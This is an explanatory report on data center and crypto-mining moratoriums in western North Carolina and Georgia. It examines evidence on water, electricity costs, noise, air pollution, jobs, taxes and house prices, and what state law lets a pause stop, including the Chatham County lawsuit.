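Officials in Haywood County began studying crypto mining in early 2023, after hearing about the problems farther west. On November 1, 2023, the county commissioners tightened their rules for high-impact industries. The rules require distance from neighbors, planted buffers and screening, and they limit water and energy use. An industry that exceeds the limits needs a permit. A county spokesperson told Blue Ridge Public Radio that the county couldn't ban crypto mines or data centers outright because it has no zoning.

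Waynesville does have zoning, and two weeks later it passed its ban on crypto mining and its limits on data centers. Elizabeth Teague, the town's development services director, was concerned at first about noise and, after more research, about the wider environmental effects. The town's reading list for its planning board starts with a CNN report on a noisy mine in Murphy and a petition from Cherokee County.

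Clyde, a town of perhaps 1,500 people just downriver from Canton, followed with its own 12-month moratorium on April 16, 2026. Nobody had asked about building a data center there, and the town has no obvious place for a large one. When the mayor asked at the hearing whether anyone supported data centers, nobody came forward, according to Smoky Mountain News' *Clyde enacts moratorium as broader data center fight builds*. Some residents wanted a pause of several years, but Frank Lay, the mayor pro tem and an attorney, said a year was generally the longest the town could justify for research.

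Lay also worried that state legislators might take away local governments' power to regulate data centers. They have done similar things before, as when the 2023–24 budget barred cities and counties from restricting plastic bags and other packaging. Candidates from both parties in the area's legislative races told Smoky Mountain News that they opposed doing the same with data centers. Pless, who had supported Canton's pause, lost his primary in March, partly because he had helped take away nearby Maggie Valley's authority over land outside its limits.

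The environmental groups' letter to Canton lists six communities with recent moratoriums or zoning changes. The list can mislead, because Cherokee County's pause had expired and Madison County's apparently had too. The table uses *North Carolina Moratoria*, an inventory from April 2026, for most counties, and *Jackson implements data center moratorium* (Perri, 2026) for Jackson County.

| County | What officials did | What followed |
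|---|---|---|
| Buncombe | Paused mining in May 2023 | New rules replaced the pause |
| Cherokee | Paused high-impact facilities in October 2023 | Expired |
| Clay | Paused mining, then banned it | Banned commercial data centers in January 2026 |
| Henderson | Paused mining for 60 days in May 2023 | Mines now need a special use permit |
| Jackson | Paused data centers in August 2026 | Due to end in August 2027 |
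| Madison | Paused data processing and mining in June 2023 | Apparently expired without new rules |
| McDowell | Paused mining | Banned new mines in January 2024 |
| Swain | Paused data centers in April 2026 | Due to last 12 months |

The early pauses were mostly about crypto mining, while those from 2026 are about data centers. *North Carolina Moratoria* (2026) puts the threshold for Clay County's data center ban at 2 megawatts, which would stop even fairly small projects. Jackson County's planning director, Michael Poston, said one reason to act early is that a county may have trouble changing the rules for a data center once it is operating.

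### What Canton has done since the vote

In March 2026, Canton bought 35 acres of the mill property for $12.5 million, almost four times what Spirtas Worldwide had paid for the entire 700 acres 14 months earlier. The purchase included warehouses, a distribution center and a wood chip yard. Canton plans to build a new wastewater plant there for about $75 million, and Smathers expects state and federal grants to cover nearly all of it. In July the aldermen voted to start negotiating a design contract with one of three bidders, according to the Town of Canton (2026).

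The purchase gives Canton more control over those 35 acres than a moratorium does. As the owner, the town can refuse to sell or lease them to a data center company, even after the pause ends. For the rest of the site, Canton still depends on zoning and Eric Spirtas's plans.

He has said he doesn't know what he will build, but he imagines a mix of housing, shops, tourism and cleaner manufacturing, perhaps with a hotel and an amphitheater. *Community planning sessions zero in on Canton's future* (Perrotti, 2026) reports that in August his company discussed principles such as strengthening the local economy, working with nature and planning for floods. These principles are too general to rule out a data center. Participants at one planning session mostly wanted the site to be walkable and to leave room for nature. Smathers would like a university facility, a health care employer and a museum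 of the town's history.

Consultants have meanwhile written a comprehensive plan, a long-term guide to where and how the town should grow. The Town of Canton's *Our Vision* describes the plan and a rewrite of the zoning code as two parts of one process, with the mill site as a priority. The plan's final draft is dated October 20, and Smathers first saw it at a meeting in November. Town leaders stayed out of the drafting to keep it objective, according to *Canton's new course* (Perrotti, 2026).

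In the residents' survey for the plan, 83% of respondents supported investing in parks, trails and open space. When asked to choose the main priority, 47% chose infrastructure and transportation, and 29% chose parks. These results suggest that many residents want a different kind of town from the one the mill supported, but they don't show how many would accept a data center in exchange for lower taxes or water rates.

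The aldermen plan to hold a hearing on the comprehensive plan on December 17, 2026, 56 days before the moratorium ends, and then vote on it. The plan will guide future development rules, but the town will still need to add limits on data centers to its code. Durham County's schedule allows about five months between a draft and final rules, so Canton will have to hurry to finish a full zoning rewrite in time. A short amendment covering only data centers and crypto mines, like Waynesville's, would be quicker.

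The aldermen could also extend the pause, but they apparently hadn't announced an extension by early December. Demolition isn't due to finish until about March 2027, and the flood work will take longer, so nobody is likely to start building a data center at the mill in February. But a company could submit an application before the site is ready and try to hold the town to its old rules.

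## What does the evidence say about water, power, noise and jobs?

People in Cobb County, Lowndes County and Canton argued about data centers that nobody had designed yet. The best way to test their claims is to look at data centers that companies have built or planned elsewhere in Georgia. These projects provide fairly good evidence on water, some on power bills, and very little on noise, air pollution or house prices.

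### Do data centers use a million gallons a day?

Cole Blackwell, general manager of the Cobb County-Marietta Water Authority, warned that a data center may use more than a million gallons of water a day and had heard of some using three million, according to 95.5 WSB's *Water providers warn data center growth could strain metro Atlanta’s water supply*. Blackwell also recalled the 2007 drought, when Lake Lanier, the region's main reservoir, was going dry.

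A million gallons a day is about what 3,650 American households use. This estimate is based on a comparison in Quartz (2026) of 7 billion gallons to a year's supply for 70,000 households, or about 274 gallons per household per day. At 100 gallons per person per day, the planning figure that Johnson and Benoit use, a million gallons would supply 10,000 people, which agrees well with the household estimate.

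The best-documented case is Google's data center in Douglas County, west of Atlanta. It evaporated 366 million gallons of water, according to a company report that WSB-TV cites. If that is one year's use, it used about a million gallons a day. Blackwell's warning is therefore realistic for a large data center with evaporative cooling.

Very little of Google's water was drinking water, though. In 2021 the site withdrew 422 million gallons, of which 13.2 million were potable, according to Trellis. That is 3%, or as much as 130 households use. The rest was wastewater that the local water authority had treated at a separate facility, which Google financed. Using wastewater spares the reservoir but still leaves less water in the river, because the authority normally releases treated wastewater downstream and Google evaporates more than four-fifths of what it takes. Few other places in Georgia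 have such a system, the authority's director told WABE in *Data centers use a lot of water*.

Construction can use a lot of water too. In 2025, residents of a subdivision in Fayetteville, south of Atlanta, noticed low water pressure. County officials then found two large, unbilled connections at a data center campus that QTS was building nearby. QTS had used more than 29 million gallons, probably over about four months, according to *Georgia residents seethe over 30M gallons of missing water* (Skibell, 2026). That is roughly 240,000 gallons a day, or as much as 880 households use. QTS attributed the water use to concrete work, dust control and site preparation.

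Fayette County denied that the project affects residents' water pressure. Its *Facts about the QTS Fayetteville Data Center Campus Project* (2026) puts QTS's use over the past year at less than 1% of the 17.3 million gallons the system produces each day. The four months of unbilled use work out to about 1.4%. That is too little to lower pressure across the county, although a heavy draw might affect nearby pipes. Pressure readings from the subdivision would show whether it did.

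Even the figure of 29 million gallons is a little uncertain. The county said it charged $6.46 per 1,000 gallons, but at that rate the $147,474 bill would cover only 22.8 million gallons. Either the county charged less for some of the water or one of the figures is wrong.

QTS says its closed-loop system won't consume water for cooling, and that kitchens and bathrooms will use as much water as four households, or about 1,100 gallons a day for a campus of up to 16 buildings. That estimate looks optimistic, since the closed-loop requests Johnson and Benoit describe typically start at 5,000 gallons. But even 50 times QTS's estimate would be a small fraction of what Google evaporates. Meter readings can't yet confirm QTS's claims because the campus is only partly open and the company expects to keep building for three to five years.

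The reports from Newton County, east of Atlanta, are more worrying but harder to check. Fortune (2026) reports that a Meta data center there disrupted private wells, leaving families to haul water and replace appliances clogged with sediment. Meta uses 10% of the county's daily water, according to a Politico figure cited by the website Live in the Future. Drought and nearby digging can also affect wells, so establishing that Meta was responsible would require measurements from before and after construction.

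Supporters of data centers usually cite overall figures on water use. Data centers accounted for 0.7% of Georgia's water consumption in 2025, according to *Data Center Myth v. Reality* (2026), an infographic from the advocacy group Taxpayers Protection Alliance. WSB-TV reports that the industry also cites a Virginia state study, which found that most data centers use less than 7 million gallons a year, about as much as a large office building.

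Both figures may be right, but they are little help to a county with one very large proposal. Project Sail's own estimate of its water need in Coweta County was 6 million gallons a day, so it would pass the Virginia figure on its second day. Its maximum request was 9 million gallons a day, a third of the county's daily allotment, WABE reported.

Large water requests often shrink. One speculative project in metro Atlanta cut its request from 9 million gallons a day to 390,000, according to slides posted by the University of Kansas. A data center with closed-loop cooling can use less than 100,000 gallons a day, according to the Metropolitan North Georgia Water Planning District's *Why Water Planning for Data Centers Matters*. The claim about a million gallons is therefore true of some large data centers with evaporative cooling, but of almost none with a sealed system and no cooling tower.

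### Why saving water can take more electricity

Water absorbs a lot of heat as it turns into vapor, so an evaporative system can remove heat with relatively little power. A sealed system has to pass the heat to the outside air. Air carries heat poorly, so fans have to move a lot of air. On a hot Georgia afternoon, the air may also be too warm to cool the liquid to the temperature the servers need. Chillers then have to pump the heat outside, as a home air conditioner does.

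This is the main reason most large water-cooled data centers still use evaporation, according to the University of Georgia. Blackwell described it as a choice between using more water and using more power.

It is less clear how much more power closed-loop systems use. WABE reports that they need "far more electricity". Google estimates that water cooling uses about 10% less energy than air cooling, according to the Free Press Journal. Google has an interest in defending its water use, so its figure is unlikely to understate the energy saving. The figure is also one company's average, and a less efficient operator could do worse.

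Power plants also need cooling water, so closed-loop cooling at a data center may only move the water use elsewhere. Figures from Manganiello (2026), the water policy director at the environmental group Chattahoochee Riverkeeper, allow a rough check. Project Sail would evaporate 4 million gallons a day and require 910 megawatts. At that rate, a 100-megawatt data center with the same cooling would evaporate about 440,000 gallons a day.

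Plant McDonough, a gas plant in Cobb County, consumes 7.5 million gallons of water a day and can generate 2,530 megawatts, so it consumes about 3,000 gallons a day per megawatt of capacity. Google's estimate implies that a sealed cooling system would need 11 megawatts more than an evaporative one. Generating that extra power would consume about 33,000 gallons a day, but the data center would save more than ten times that on site. Even if the sealed system doubled the data center's electricity use, it would still use less water overall.

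By the same calculation, supplying the first 100 megawatts would take about 300,000 gallons of water a day at such a plant, whatever cooling the data center uses. A closed-loop data center may therefore cause more water use at a power plant than in its own building. The true amount could be higher, because the calculation assumes the plant always runs at full capacity. It could also be close to zero if the electricity comes from solar panels.

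### Could a data center drain the aquifer under Valdosta?

Metro Atlanta depends on rivers and lakes because its granite bedrock holds little water. Valdosta pumps its water from the Upper Floridan Aquifer, a thick layer of porous limestone that starts about 200 feet below the city.

In 2025, Valdosta withdrew an average of 9.374 million gallons of water a day, and its state permit allows 15.3 million, according to the City of Valdosta's *Water Quality Report*. The city could therefore withdraw about 5.9 million more gallons a day under its permit. The table compares this margin with the figures people have cited for data centers.

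| Data center's daily use | Equivalent in households | Share of Valdosta's unused permit |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 gallons, a high closed-loop request | 180 | 0.8% |
| 1 million gallons | 3,650 | 17% |
| 5 million gallons, the upper figure in Labrada's article | 18,250 | 84% |

These are shares of a legal limit, and the city would also need wells, pipes and treatment to deliver the water. According to Georgia EPD, the state's environmental regulator, the city has planned a new well that could pump 2.5 million gallons a day, with a treatment plant, at a cost of about $12 million. A data center that used 5 million gallons a day would need two such wells.

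Growth in Lowndes County will also use some of its spare water capacity. The Suwannee-Satilla Regional Water Planning Council's *Gap Analysis Technical Memorandum* (2019) forecast that the county's public water systems would need 16.6 million gallons a day by 2050. They had permits for 19 million, so a data center using one million gallons a day would take about 40% of the remaining 2.4 million.

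The council put the aquifer's sustainable yield, the amount people can pump before water levels or flows cross certain thresholds, at 868 million to 982 million gallons a day across south-central Georgia and the eastern coastal plain. Planners expected demand to stay below that through 2050. According to Georgia Water Planning's *Suwannee-Satilla Region Technical Information*, the region's newer plan also shows enough groundwater for the next 40 years, though rivers and streams may at times fall short in several counties, including Lowndes. Five million gallons a day would be about half a percent of the aquifer's yield, so the evidence contradicts the fear that a data center would drain it.

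Farms use far more water. In 2015 they accounted for 58% of the region's water demand from groundwater alone. Manganiello estimates that an 80-acre irrigated field consumes an average of 71,000 gallons a day over the year. Project Arrowhead, a data center planned on 1,066 acres in Irwin County, north of Valdosta, would pump less than that, 50,000 gallons a day from its own well.

Arrowhead would be the first data center in Georgia known to draw directly from the Floridan aquifer, according to the Georgia Water Coalition, quoted in WWALS's *Review, Project Arrowhead, DRI 4689, Irwin County, GA* (2026). The 50,000 gallons is only an estimate from the application. John Quarterman asked in WWALS's *Project Arrowhead in Irwin County considered risk to Alapaha River* (2026) who had made the estimate and whether anyone independent had checked it. He also wanted the state to study how pumping would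 affect nearby farm wells, which a regional yield figure can't show.

George Fisher's worry about whether the water would stay safe to drink deserves more attention than the worry about running out. Contaminants can travel through cracks and caverns in the limestone near Valdosta. Just north of the city, a sinkhole in the bed of the Withlacoochee River takes in about 20 cubic feet of water per second in the wet season, or 13 million gallons a day, which is more than the city pumps. In parts of Lowndes County, the aquifer also has no protective layer of clay or other sediment above it, according to USGS's *Upper Floridan*.

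River water carries organic matter into the aquifer. Chlorine reacts with this matter during treatment to form by-products that are harmful over many years, and Valdosta's water exceeded federal limits for some of them in 2025. No data center caused that, but it is a good reason to find out whether runoff from the Coleman Road property could reach the sinkhole, and to regulate how operators store diesel and coolant.

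Stormwater could be the biggest water problem on Coleman Road. Roofs and pavement would cover 30.8% of the Arrowhead site. At the same share, they would cover 221 of the 719 acres on Coleman Road, and an inch of rain on that area is about 6 million gallons. Ponds can hold that much water if they are big enough, but Quarterman complained that the Arrowhead application included no analysis of the size needed.

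### How many homes is 100 megawatts?

A data center that drew 100 megawatts all year would use as much electricity as 73,000 average Georgia homes. The calculation uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month as an average household's use, a figure in AJC (2025), the website of The Atlanta Journal-Constitution:

- 100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours = 876 million kilowatt-hours a year
- 1,000 kilowatt-hours × 12 months = 12,000 kilowatt-hours per home a year
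- 876 million ÷ 12,000 = 73,000 homes

At Johnson and Benoit's figure of 650 homes per megawatt, 100 megawatts would supply 65,000 homes, which is close. Newsday (2025) reported that Georgia Power equates 10,000 megawatts with 4 million homes, so 100 megawatts would supply only 40,000. The utility probably bases its figure on peak demand, because it has to build enough capacity for the hours when air conditioners push a home's use far above its yearly average.

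At the average use of about 50% that Smith and colleagues report, a data center with a 100-megawatt connection would match 36,500 homes.

Data centers do use enormous amounts of power. OpenAI's planned data center near Savannah would use as much electricity as 2.3 million homes if it ran at its full contracted power all year. For comparison, Georgia Power has 2.7 million customers of all kinds. Data centers already used 6.4% of the state's electricity in 2025, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which presents the figure as proof that data centers aren't a burden.

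### How new power plants reach household bills

Georgia Power recovers the cost of a new plant, along with a profit, from all its customers through its base rates. The Public Service Commission decides how much the utility may collect in total. It then divides that amount among homes, businesses and industry, largely according to how much power each group uses at the peak hour of each month. In a letter to the commission, NRDC (2026) and two other environmental groups warned that this method could assign homes roughly half the cost of plants needed for OpenAI's data center.

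New data centers raise the power system's costs, but they also pay part of them. Suppose the system costs $10 billion a year and homes account for half of peak demand, so they pay $5 billion. Data centers then increase peak demand by a quarter, which reduces the homes' share to 40%. If the new plants and lines cost $2.5 billion a year, the total is $12.5 billion and homes still pay $5 billion. Homes pay $5.6 billion if the additions cost $4 billion, and $4.6 billion if they cost $1.5 billion.

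The example uses invented numbers but illustrates the disagreement. Households gain if data centers bring in more revenue than they add in costs, and lose if new capacity is much more expensive than the utility's existing capacity or if the utility builds for data centers that never arrive.

Current bills don't show who will pay for power plants that will run for decades, because the Georgia Public Service Commission says it has frozen base rates through 2028. Other charges can still change. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance credits Georgia Power's expansion with a cut of about $4 a month from June 2026, but a change in one summer doesn't show who will pay over the plants' lifetimes.

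Georgia Power promises that revenue from large customers will put "downward pressure" of at least $8.50 a month on a typical household's bill. AJC explains that this is a pledge to make new rates $8.50 lower than they otherwise would have been, not a discount. The commission's staff conceded that any relief could be short-lived. Much of the hearing before the December 2025 vote was about whether the utility had enough evidence for the figure, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Georgia regulators approve massive power grid expansion to serve data centers* (2025).

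The staff also roughly estimated that the new plants would put upward pressure of at least $20 a month on bills, according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group. If both numbers are right, a typical bill will rise by at least $11.50.

In August 2026, Georgia Power projected that OpenAI and other large customers would save households about $15 a month from 2029, according to 95.5 WSB's *Georgia Power says OpenAI deal could save customers about $15 a month* (2026). That is nearly double the earlier promise but less than the staff's $20. The staff's figure was a rough estimate made before the OpenAI contract, so it isn't a forecast of what people will pay. But the utility's statement is misleading if households take it to mean their bills will be $15 lower than they are now.

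### What the large-load rules protect against

When Georgia Power asked for new rules in late 2024, it described two risks that utilities face under ordinary electricity contracts. A large customer may use less power than the utility built for, or it may leave before paying for what the utility built. The Georgia Public Service Commission approved the rules in January 2025 for new customers of 100 megawatts or more. The rules allow contracts of up to 15 years instead of five and make the customer pay for power plants and lines as well as its own connection (Georgia Public Service Commission, 2025).

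The main protection is a minimum bill. Each month the customer pays the normal rate for its electricity or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher, so even a half-empty data center pays at least the minimum. If the customer leaves early, it owes the minimum for every remaining month of the contract. It also has to put up collateral so the utility can collect if it fails.

These are real protections, but they depend on numbers the public can't see. When the commission approved the details in April 2025, its staff found the method for setting minimum bills reasonable in concept, but Georgia Power hadn't given them a calculation they could repeat, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order on Georgia Power Company’s Revision to Rules and Regulations* (2025). The commission can raise the normal rate later, but not the minimum in a contract the customer has already signed.

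Georgia Power's contracts can also go ahead without explicit approval. The company files each contract 30 days before signing it, and the contract goes ahead if the staff don't object in that time. If they do object, it still goes ahead unless the commissioners act within another 30 days.

The 100-megawatt threshold leaves out smaller data centers, such as the 18-megawatt project that Marietta approved. A customer can't avoid the rules by splitting a campus's load among adjoining lots, since the threshold applies to all of the customer's premises on one tract or neighboring tracts.

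NRDC's strongest objection is that 15-year contracts are too short, because power plants and lines often take 30 years or more to pay off. If the utility spread a plant's cost evenly over 30 years, half would remain when the contract ended. Unless the customer renewed or another took its place, the remaining customers could have to pay that half. NRDC wants contracts of at least 20 years and minimum bills based on at least 80% of the power a customer reserves, a level that several utilities in other states already use.

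The OpenAI contract was the first big public test of these arguments. Georgia Power filed it in July 2026 with its terms blacked out. Kann (2026) reports in *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center* that Democratic commissioners considered it risky for households. Kann and Swartz (2026) report in *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* that the commission's staff approved it in August with some new protections for ratepayers and more transparency. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy still called the process secretive in a statement by Winckler, *Georgia PSC Approves Secret OpenAI Contract*.

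Household bills could therefore rise or fall. The rules make it much less likely that residents will pay for a data center that leaves after three years. They offer less protection against one that leaves after 15 years, or against a minimum bill that was too low from the start. Publishing the length of each contract and its minimum bill would let outsiders check for both problems.

### Noise

The noise evidence is mostly neighbors' accounts, which are consistent. The complaints from Cherokee County are good evidence that an open-air cryptocurrency mine can be a constant nuisance. MountainTrue's letter to Canton quotes one resident who described the sound as "every day, all day, all night." But planners can't determine from such accounts how many decibels to allow or how far away to put the building.

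The Statesboro Herald reported that Nick Newkirk recorded about 60 decibels near Colossus 2 in Memphis, the only noise measurement in the debate. If the reading used the dB(A) scale, it is about three times the sound power that Cobb's draft rules would allow at night. The decibel level depends on how far away Newkirk stood, and traffic or other industry nearby could have contributed to it.

A better test would record the sound at the nearest homes before construction and again on a hot night when the cooling equipment is working hardest. It should also use a measure that gives more weight to the low-pitched hum that people near mines complain about.

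Johnson and Benoit quote a local rule based on whether people can hear the noise rather than on decibels. Within 1,500 feet of homes, machines such as fans and engines must have a muffler or enclosure that makes them inaudible overnight to a person with normal hearing at the nearest home. Such a rule would cover a low hum, but it would be very strict, and an operator could argue about who has normal hearing.

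Data centers and mines can be loud enough to disturb people, depending on their equipment, walls and distance from homes. A developer's promise of a quiet building therefore needs support from a noise study.

### Air pollution

Backup generators usually burn diesel, and their exhaust contains soot and nitrogen oxides. Engines that meet the US government's Tier 4 standard emit about 90% less of this pollution than older ones, according to Johnson and Benoit. A filter traps the soot, and a spray of chemicals and water reduces the nitrogen oxides.

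Running time matters just as much. An operator that tests each generator for an hour a month runs it for 12 hours a year, or 0.14% of the time. A long power outage, with dozens of engines running, would be much worse for the neighbors. Generators do pollute, but nobody in the three communities could know how much without the number of engines, their type and their hours. A local rule could require Tier 4 engines, but Cobb's draft doesn't.

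Most of the air pollution will probably occur away from the data centers. Most of the generating capacity Georgia Power proposed in 2025 would come from gas, according to AJC's *Data centers need a lot more juice. Georgia consumers fear being squeezed* (2025), and the plan includes five new gas plants. MountainTrue's warning about sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles mainly concerns fossil-fuel plants. People near those plants would breathe the exhaust, and a county that bans data centers could still have one of the plants.

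### Jobs

Opponents are right that data centers provide few permanent jobs for their size. The state auditors' estimates imply about five construction jobs for each permanent one. Those estimates cover only the growth due to Georgia's tax exemption, so they don't predict how many people one building will employ. But the examples from individual sites also show few permanent jobs, including about 30 full-time workers at Core Scientific's cryptocurrency mine in Marble.

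Construction jobs, though temporary, can last for years. QTS expects to be building in Fayetteville for another three to five years, and workers can move on to other projects in metro Atlanta. Construction work would be less likely to last that long in Canton, where a crew that finished one building might have no second one nearby.

No public document supports Pope Langdale's figure of 400 jobs for Lowndes County. The county could ask DC BLOX how many employees and contractors work at each of its existing data centers. Those counts would be better evidence than Langdale's figure or Randall Barnes's estimate of 45.

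### Property taxes

Supporters have a much better case on taxes. Skibell reported that county officials expect the QTS campus to bring in tens of millions of dollars a year in property tax. Irwin County has been promised $20 million a year. Both figures are in line with the auditors' example of a $2 billion complex, which would pay about $27.7 million after local tax breaks. These are all forecasts, while the complex in Rutherford County, North Carolina, that already pays tax brings in just over $1 million.

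The industry argues that data centers bring in this money at little public expense, because they don't fill schools or crowd the roads. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told AJC that they put a lot into a community "without draining services". That is broadly fair once construction ends, as long as the developer pays for the pipes and roads it needs. The revenue may fall over time, because servers lose value within a few years and the taxable value of the site drops unless the operator replaces them.

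Quarterman predicted that higher power bills could cancel out the tax savings in Irwin County, but a rough estimate doesn't support that. The county has roughly 10,000 residents, or perhaps 3,700 households. If each household paid $11.50 a month more for electricity, the total would be about $500,000 a year, or one-fortieth of the promised tax revenue. The argument is much stronger for neighboring counties, where Georgia Power's customers could face the same increase and receive none of the tax revenue.

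This helps explain why a county might approve a data center that its neighbors dislike, but residents may not think the money is worth it. Fayetteville's city council voted in April 2026 to ban new data centers in every zoning district, even though the QTS campus was already there and was expected to bring in revenue.

Langdale's prediction that Lowndes County could eliminate property taxes remains speculation until DC BLOX discloses what it would spend.

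### House prices

The claim that data centers lower nearby home values has the weakest support. MountainTrue mentioned "potential effects on property values" in its letter to Canton but cited no study of them. Johnson and Benoit list property values among the concerns residents may raise, which is not evidence that prices fall.

The fear is reasonable where a buyer can hear a data center or see it from the yard. Joel Dion's hesitation about buying in Foxborough is evidence that uncertainty can put off a buyer, but one case doesn't show what happens to prices. Prices could also rise, because lower property taxes could make homes in the county more attractive and a developer that needs more land may pay well for it.

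A useful study would compare the sale prices of homes near a data center with those of similar homes a few miles away, both before the announcement and after the building opened. It would need to separate homes within earshot from the rest of the county, because a small average effect could hide a large loss for a few dozen owners. Fayetteville would be a good place for this study because Annelise Park, the subdivision that reported low water pressure, is close to a campus that is already partly open.

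## What can a moratorium legally stop in Georgia and North Carolina?

Fears about water, noise or power bills can justify a pause, but state law determines which projects it can stop. A North Carolina statute sets out each step of a development moratorium. Georgia has no such statute, so its cities and counties rely on their general zoning powers and past court decisions. In both states, a pause is most effective when nobody has applied yet, as in Canton and Cobb County, and least effective against a developer who already has permits and has spent money.

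### What a North Carolina board must do first

The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 160D-107. Moratoria* lets local governments pause any development approval required by law, such as a zoning permit or site plan approval. They can't use a pause to write rules for housing, but that limit doesn't affect data centers.

The board has to hold a public hearing before it votes. A pause of 60 days or less requires one newspaper notice at least seven days before the hearing. A longer pause requires two published notices, according to *Hit the Pause Button* by Lovelady (2023) of the University of North Carolina's School of Government. Canton's aldermen held their hearing 20 days after calling it. A board can skip the hearing only if there is an imminent and substantial threat to public health or safety, and a data center that nobody has proposed is unlikely to qualify.

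The ordinance must then contain four statements:

1. The problem that makes the pause necessary, the alternatives the board considered, and why they weren't adequate.
2. The approvals the pause will stop, and how stopping them will help.
3. The end date, and why the pause needs to last that long.
4. What the local government will do during the pause, and when.

Canton's January proposal named the approvals the town would stop and the effects staff would study. A town in Canton's position can reasonably prefer a pause to the alternatives. It would be guessing at limits on noise and water if it changed its code immediately, and it might have to judge a project under its old rules if it waited for an application.

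*Moratorium Nation* (2026), an analysis of 348 moratorium texts on data centers, solar farms and other infrastructure, found that fewer than one in four contained the findings courts expect, and 59% did not define the use being paused.

### How long a pause can last

The statute sets no maximum length for a pause, but the length must be reasonable given the conditions that prompted it. The pause can't last longer than the local government needs to resolve those conditions.

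Canton's 12-month moratorium looks defensible, as long as the town uses the time. It had to study an unfamiliar industry and change its code, and Durham County allowed itself nine months for similar work. A landowner could argue that Canton didn't need a year because it had no application to review, but the study and code changes take about as long whether or not anyone has applied.

Renewing a pause is harder because the board must have taken all the reasonable and feasible steps it promised in the original ordinance, and new facts or conditions must justify more time. Canton would need to cite something new, perhaps the changes that state legislators made to land-use law in July 2026. Staff delays alone wouldn't be enough. The aldermen would also have to hold another hearing and adopt the four statements again, so they would probably have to start in January to extend the pause before February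 11, 2027.

### Which projects a pause can't touch

North Carolina exempts several kinds of projects from a moratorium unless there is an imminent threat to health or safety. Most of the exemptions protect vested rights, which are landowners' legal claims to proceed under earlier rules.

| What the owner has | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|
| A valid building permit | Exempt |
| A special use permit application that the local government has accepted as complete | Exempt |
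| An approved site-specific vesting plan, which locks in the rules for one project | Exempt |
| Substantial spending, in good faith, that relied on an earlier valid approval | Exempt |
| A subdivision plat under review before the board called the hearing | Exempt |
| A complete application for another approval, filed before the pause took effect | Waits, then the owner can choose the old or new rules |
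| Suitable zoning and nothing else | The pause applies |

The choice between old and new rules is called permit choice. It means a pause can delay a project without subjecting it to rules the local government writes during the pause.

Canton had no known data center application, so none of these protections obviously applied there. Spirtas Worldwide, which is tearing down the paper mill, came closest to qualifying because demolition counts as development in North Carolina. But chief executive Eric Spirtas says he doesn't know what he will build, so he would have trouble showing that the company's spending was for a data center.

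### The lawsuit against Chatham County

Chatham County, west of Raleigh, adopted a 12-month moratorium on the same day as Canton. The county wanted time to study water, energy, noise and pollution before anyone got a permit, according to Chatham County's *Data Center Moratorium*. Unlike in Canton, a developer already had a site there.

Eco TIP West, a land development company, owns more than 400 acres of industrial land in the county and plans a 750-megawatt data center there, partly for cryptocurrency mining. It sued on April 23, 2026. Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026) is one side's account, but it quotes many of the county's documents.

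In October 2025, Duke Energy needed proof that the zoning allowed a data center before it would keep the project's place in line for electricity. County planners confirmed in writing that a data center was allowed by right if the site had public water and sewer service, and the next day they confirmed that it had both. Less than three months later, the county manager told the commissioners that there were no active applications or projects that a moratorium could affect. Eco TIP filed a site plan for design review at 3:09 p.m. on February 11, a few hours before the commissioners adopted the pause. The county then took the plan off the review commission's agenda.

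Eco TIP asked the court to declare the moratorium void or, failing that, to exempt the project. It also asked for damages and legal fees.

Some arguments against the ordinance are weak. Eco TIP claims that the county paused "new zoning regulation[s]" instead of development approvals, and that the statute doesn't authorize this. But in the sentence it quotes, the pause ends on a fixed date "or on approval of new zoning regulation[s]". That phrase most naturally describes when the pause ends, and another part of the ordinance covers all development approvals.

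The objection about alternatives is much stronger. In the ordinance, the county apparently said only that it had looked for alternatives and found none, but the statute requires the board to describe the alternatives and explain why they wouldn't work. The county has the burden of proving that it followed the required procedure.

Eco TIP also argued that a year was too long because the county could amend its code in 90 days. The county manager had first suggested six to eight months, but the commissioners settled on a year. Staff planned about four months of study and six to eight months to adopt the rules. This is close to Durham County's schedule, so a year was probably reasonable, but the manager's shorter first suggestion gave Eco TIP some support for its argument.

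Eco TIP also argues that Chatham can't justify its pause by citing water and electricity, because a separate provider controls the water and state regulators oversee Duke Energy. The water argument is weaker against Canton, which runs its own system, but the electricity argument could apply to its mayor's worries about the power supply.

The argument for an exemption depends on what Eco TIP spent and when. The company submitted invoices for $11.3 million and listed more than 20 county, city and state approvals for work such as demolition, grading and water lines. Most of them date from 2022 and 2023, and much of that work could have served a factory as well. The county's written confirmation about data centers came in October 2025, so Eco TIP would have to rely on the earlier permits for money it had already spent by then.

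The county didn't make that argument when Eco TIP asked for an exemption in March. Its attorney replied on March 17 that the planning department had reviewed the request and found the project wasn't exempt, but gave no reasons. The county hadn't yet filed a formal response in court when North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026) appeared.

A state judge has since exempted the developer, Eco TIP, from the moratorium, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*. Law360 also says the judge "rejected" the moratorium, which could mean the judge struck down the ordinance. That would let anyone apply, while an exemption frees only Eco TIP's project.

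The ruling suggests that counties take a legal risk when they pause data centers after a developer has started work. The risk is much smaller for Canton, where nobody has comparable permits or spending. A trial judge's decision in one county also doesn't bind judges elsewhere.

### What North Carolina towns can do after the pause

Canton may find it harder to write permanent rules than it was to adopt the pause. In North Carolina, a local government needs written consent from every affected owner to down-zone land, which includes reducing the number of uses allowed on it. Until late 2024, a local government did not need this consent if it started the change itself. State legislators then removed that exception and extended the restriction to rules that make existing nonresidential buildings or uses nonconforming, meaning out of line with the current code.

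*Twilight Zone?* (2026), an article in the Wake Forest Law Review, gives the example of a district that currently allows data centers. The local government can't ban future ones there while exempting those already built, unless all the affected owners agree. Republican senators introduced a bill to restore most of the old wording, but the restriction was still in force when Forsyth County studied its options in September 2026.

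Forsyth County, which includes Winston-Salem, allows data centers by right in many nonresidential districts, and its staff warned that the down-zoning law limits some new restrictions (Montgomery, 2026, *After rejecting one data center, Forsyth County confronts a harder question*). A proposed moratorium then failed after the county attorney said it might face legal challenges (Laissle, 2026, *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*).

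Eco TIP claims that even a temporary pause is illegal down-zoning. That seems doubtful, because legislators left the moratorium statute in place when they tightened the down-zoning rules. The claim would be much stronger against a permanent ban.

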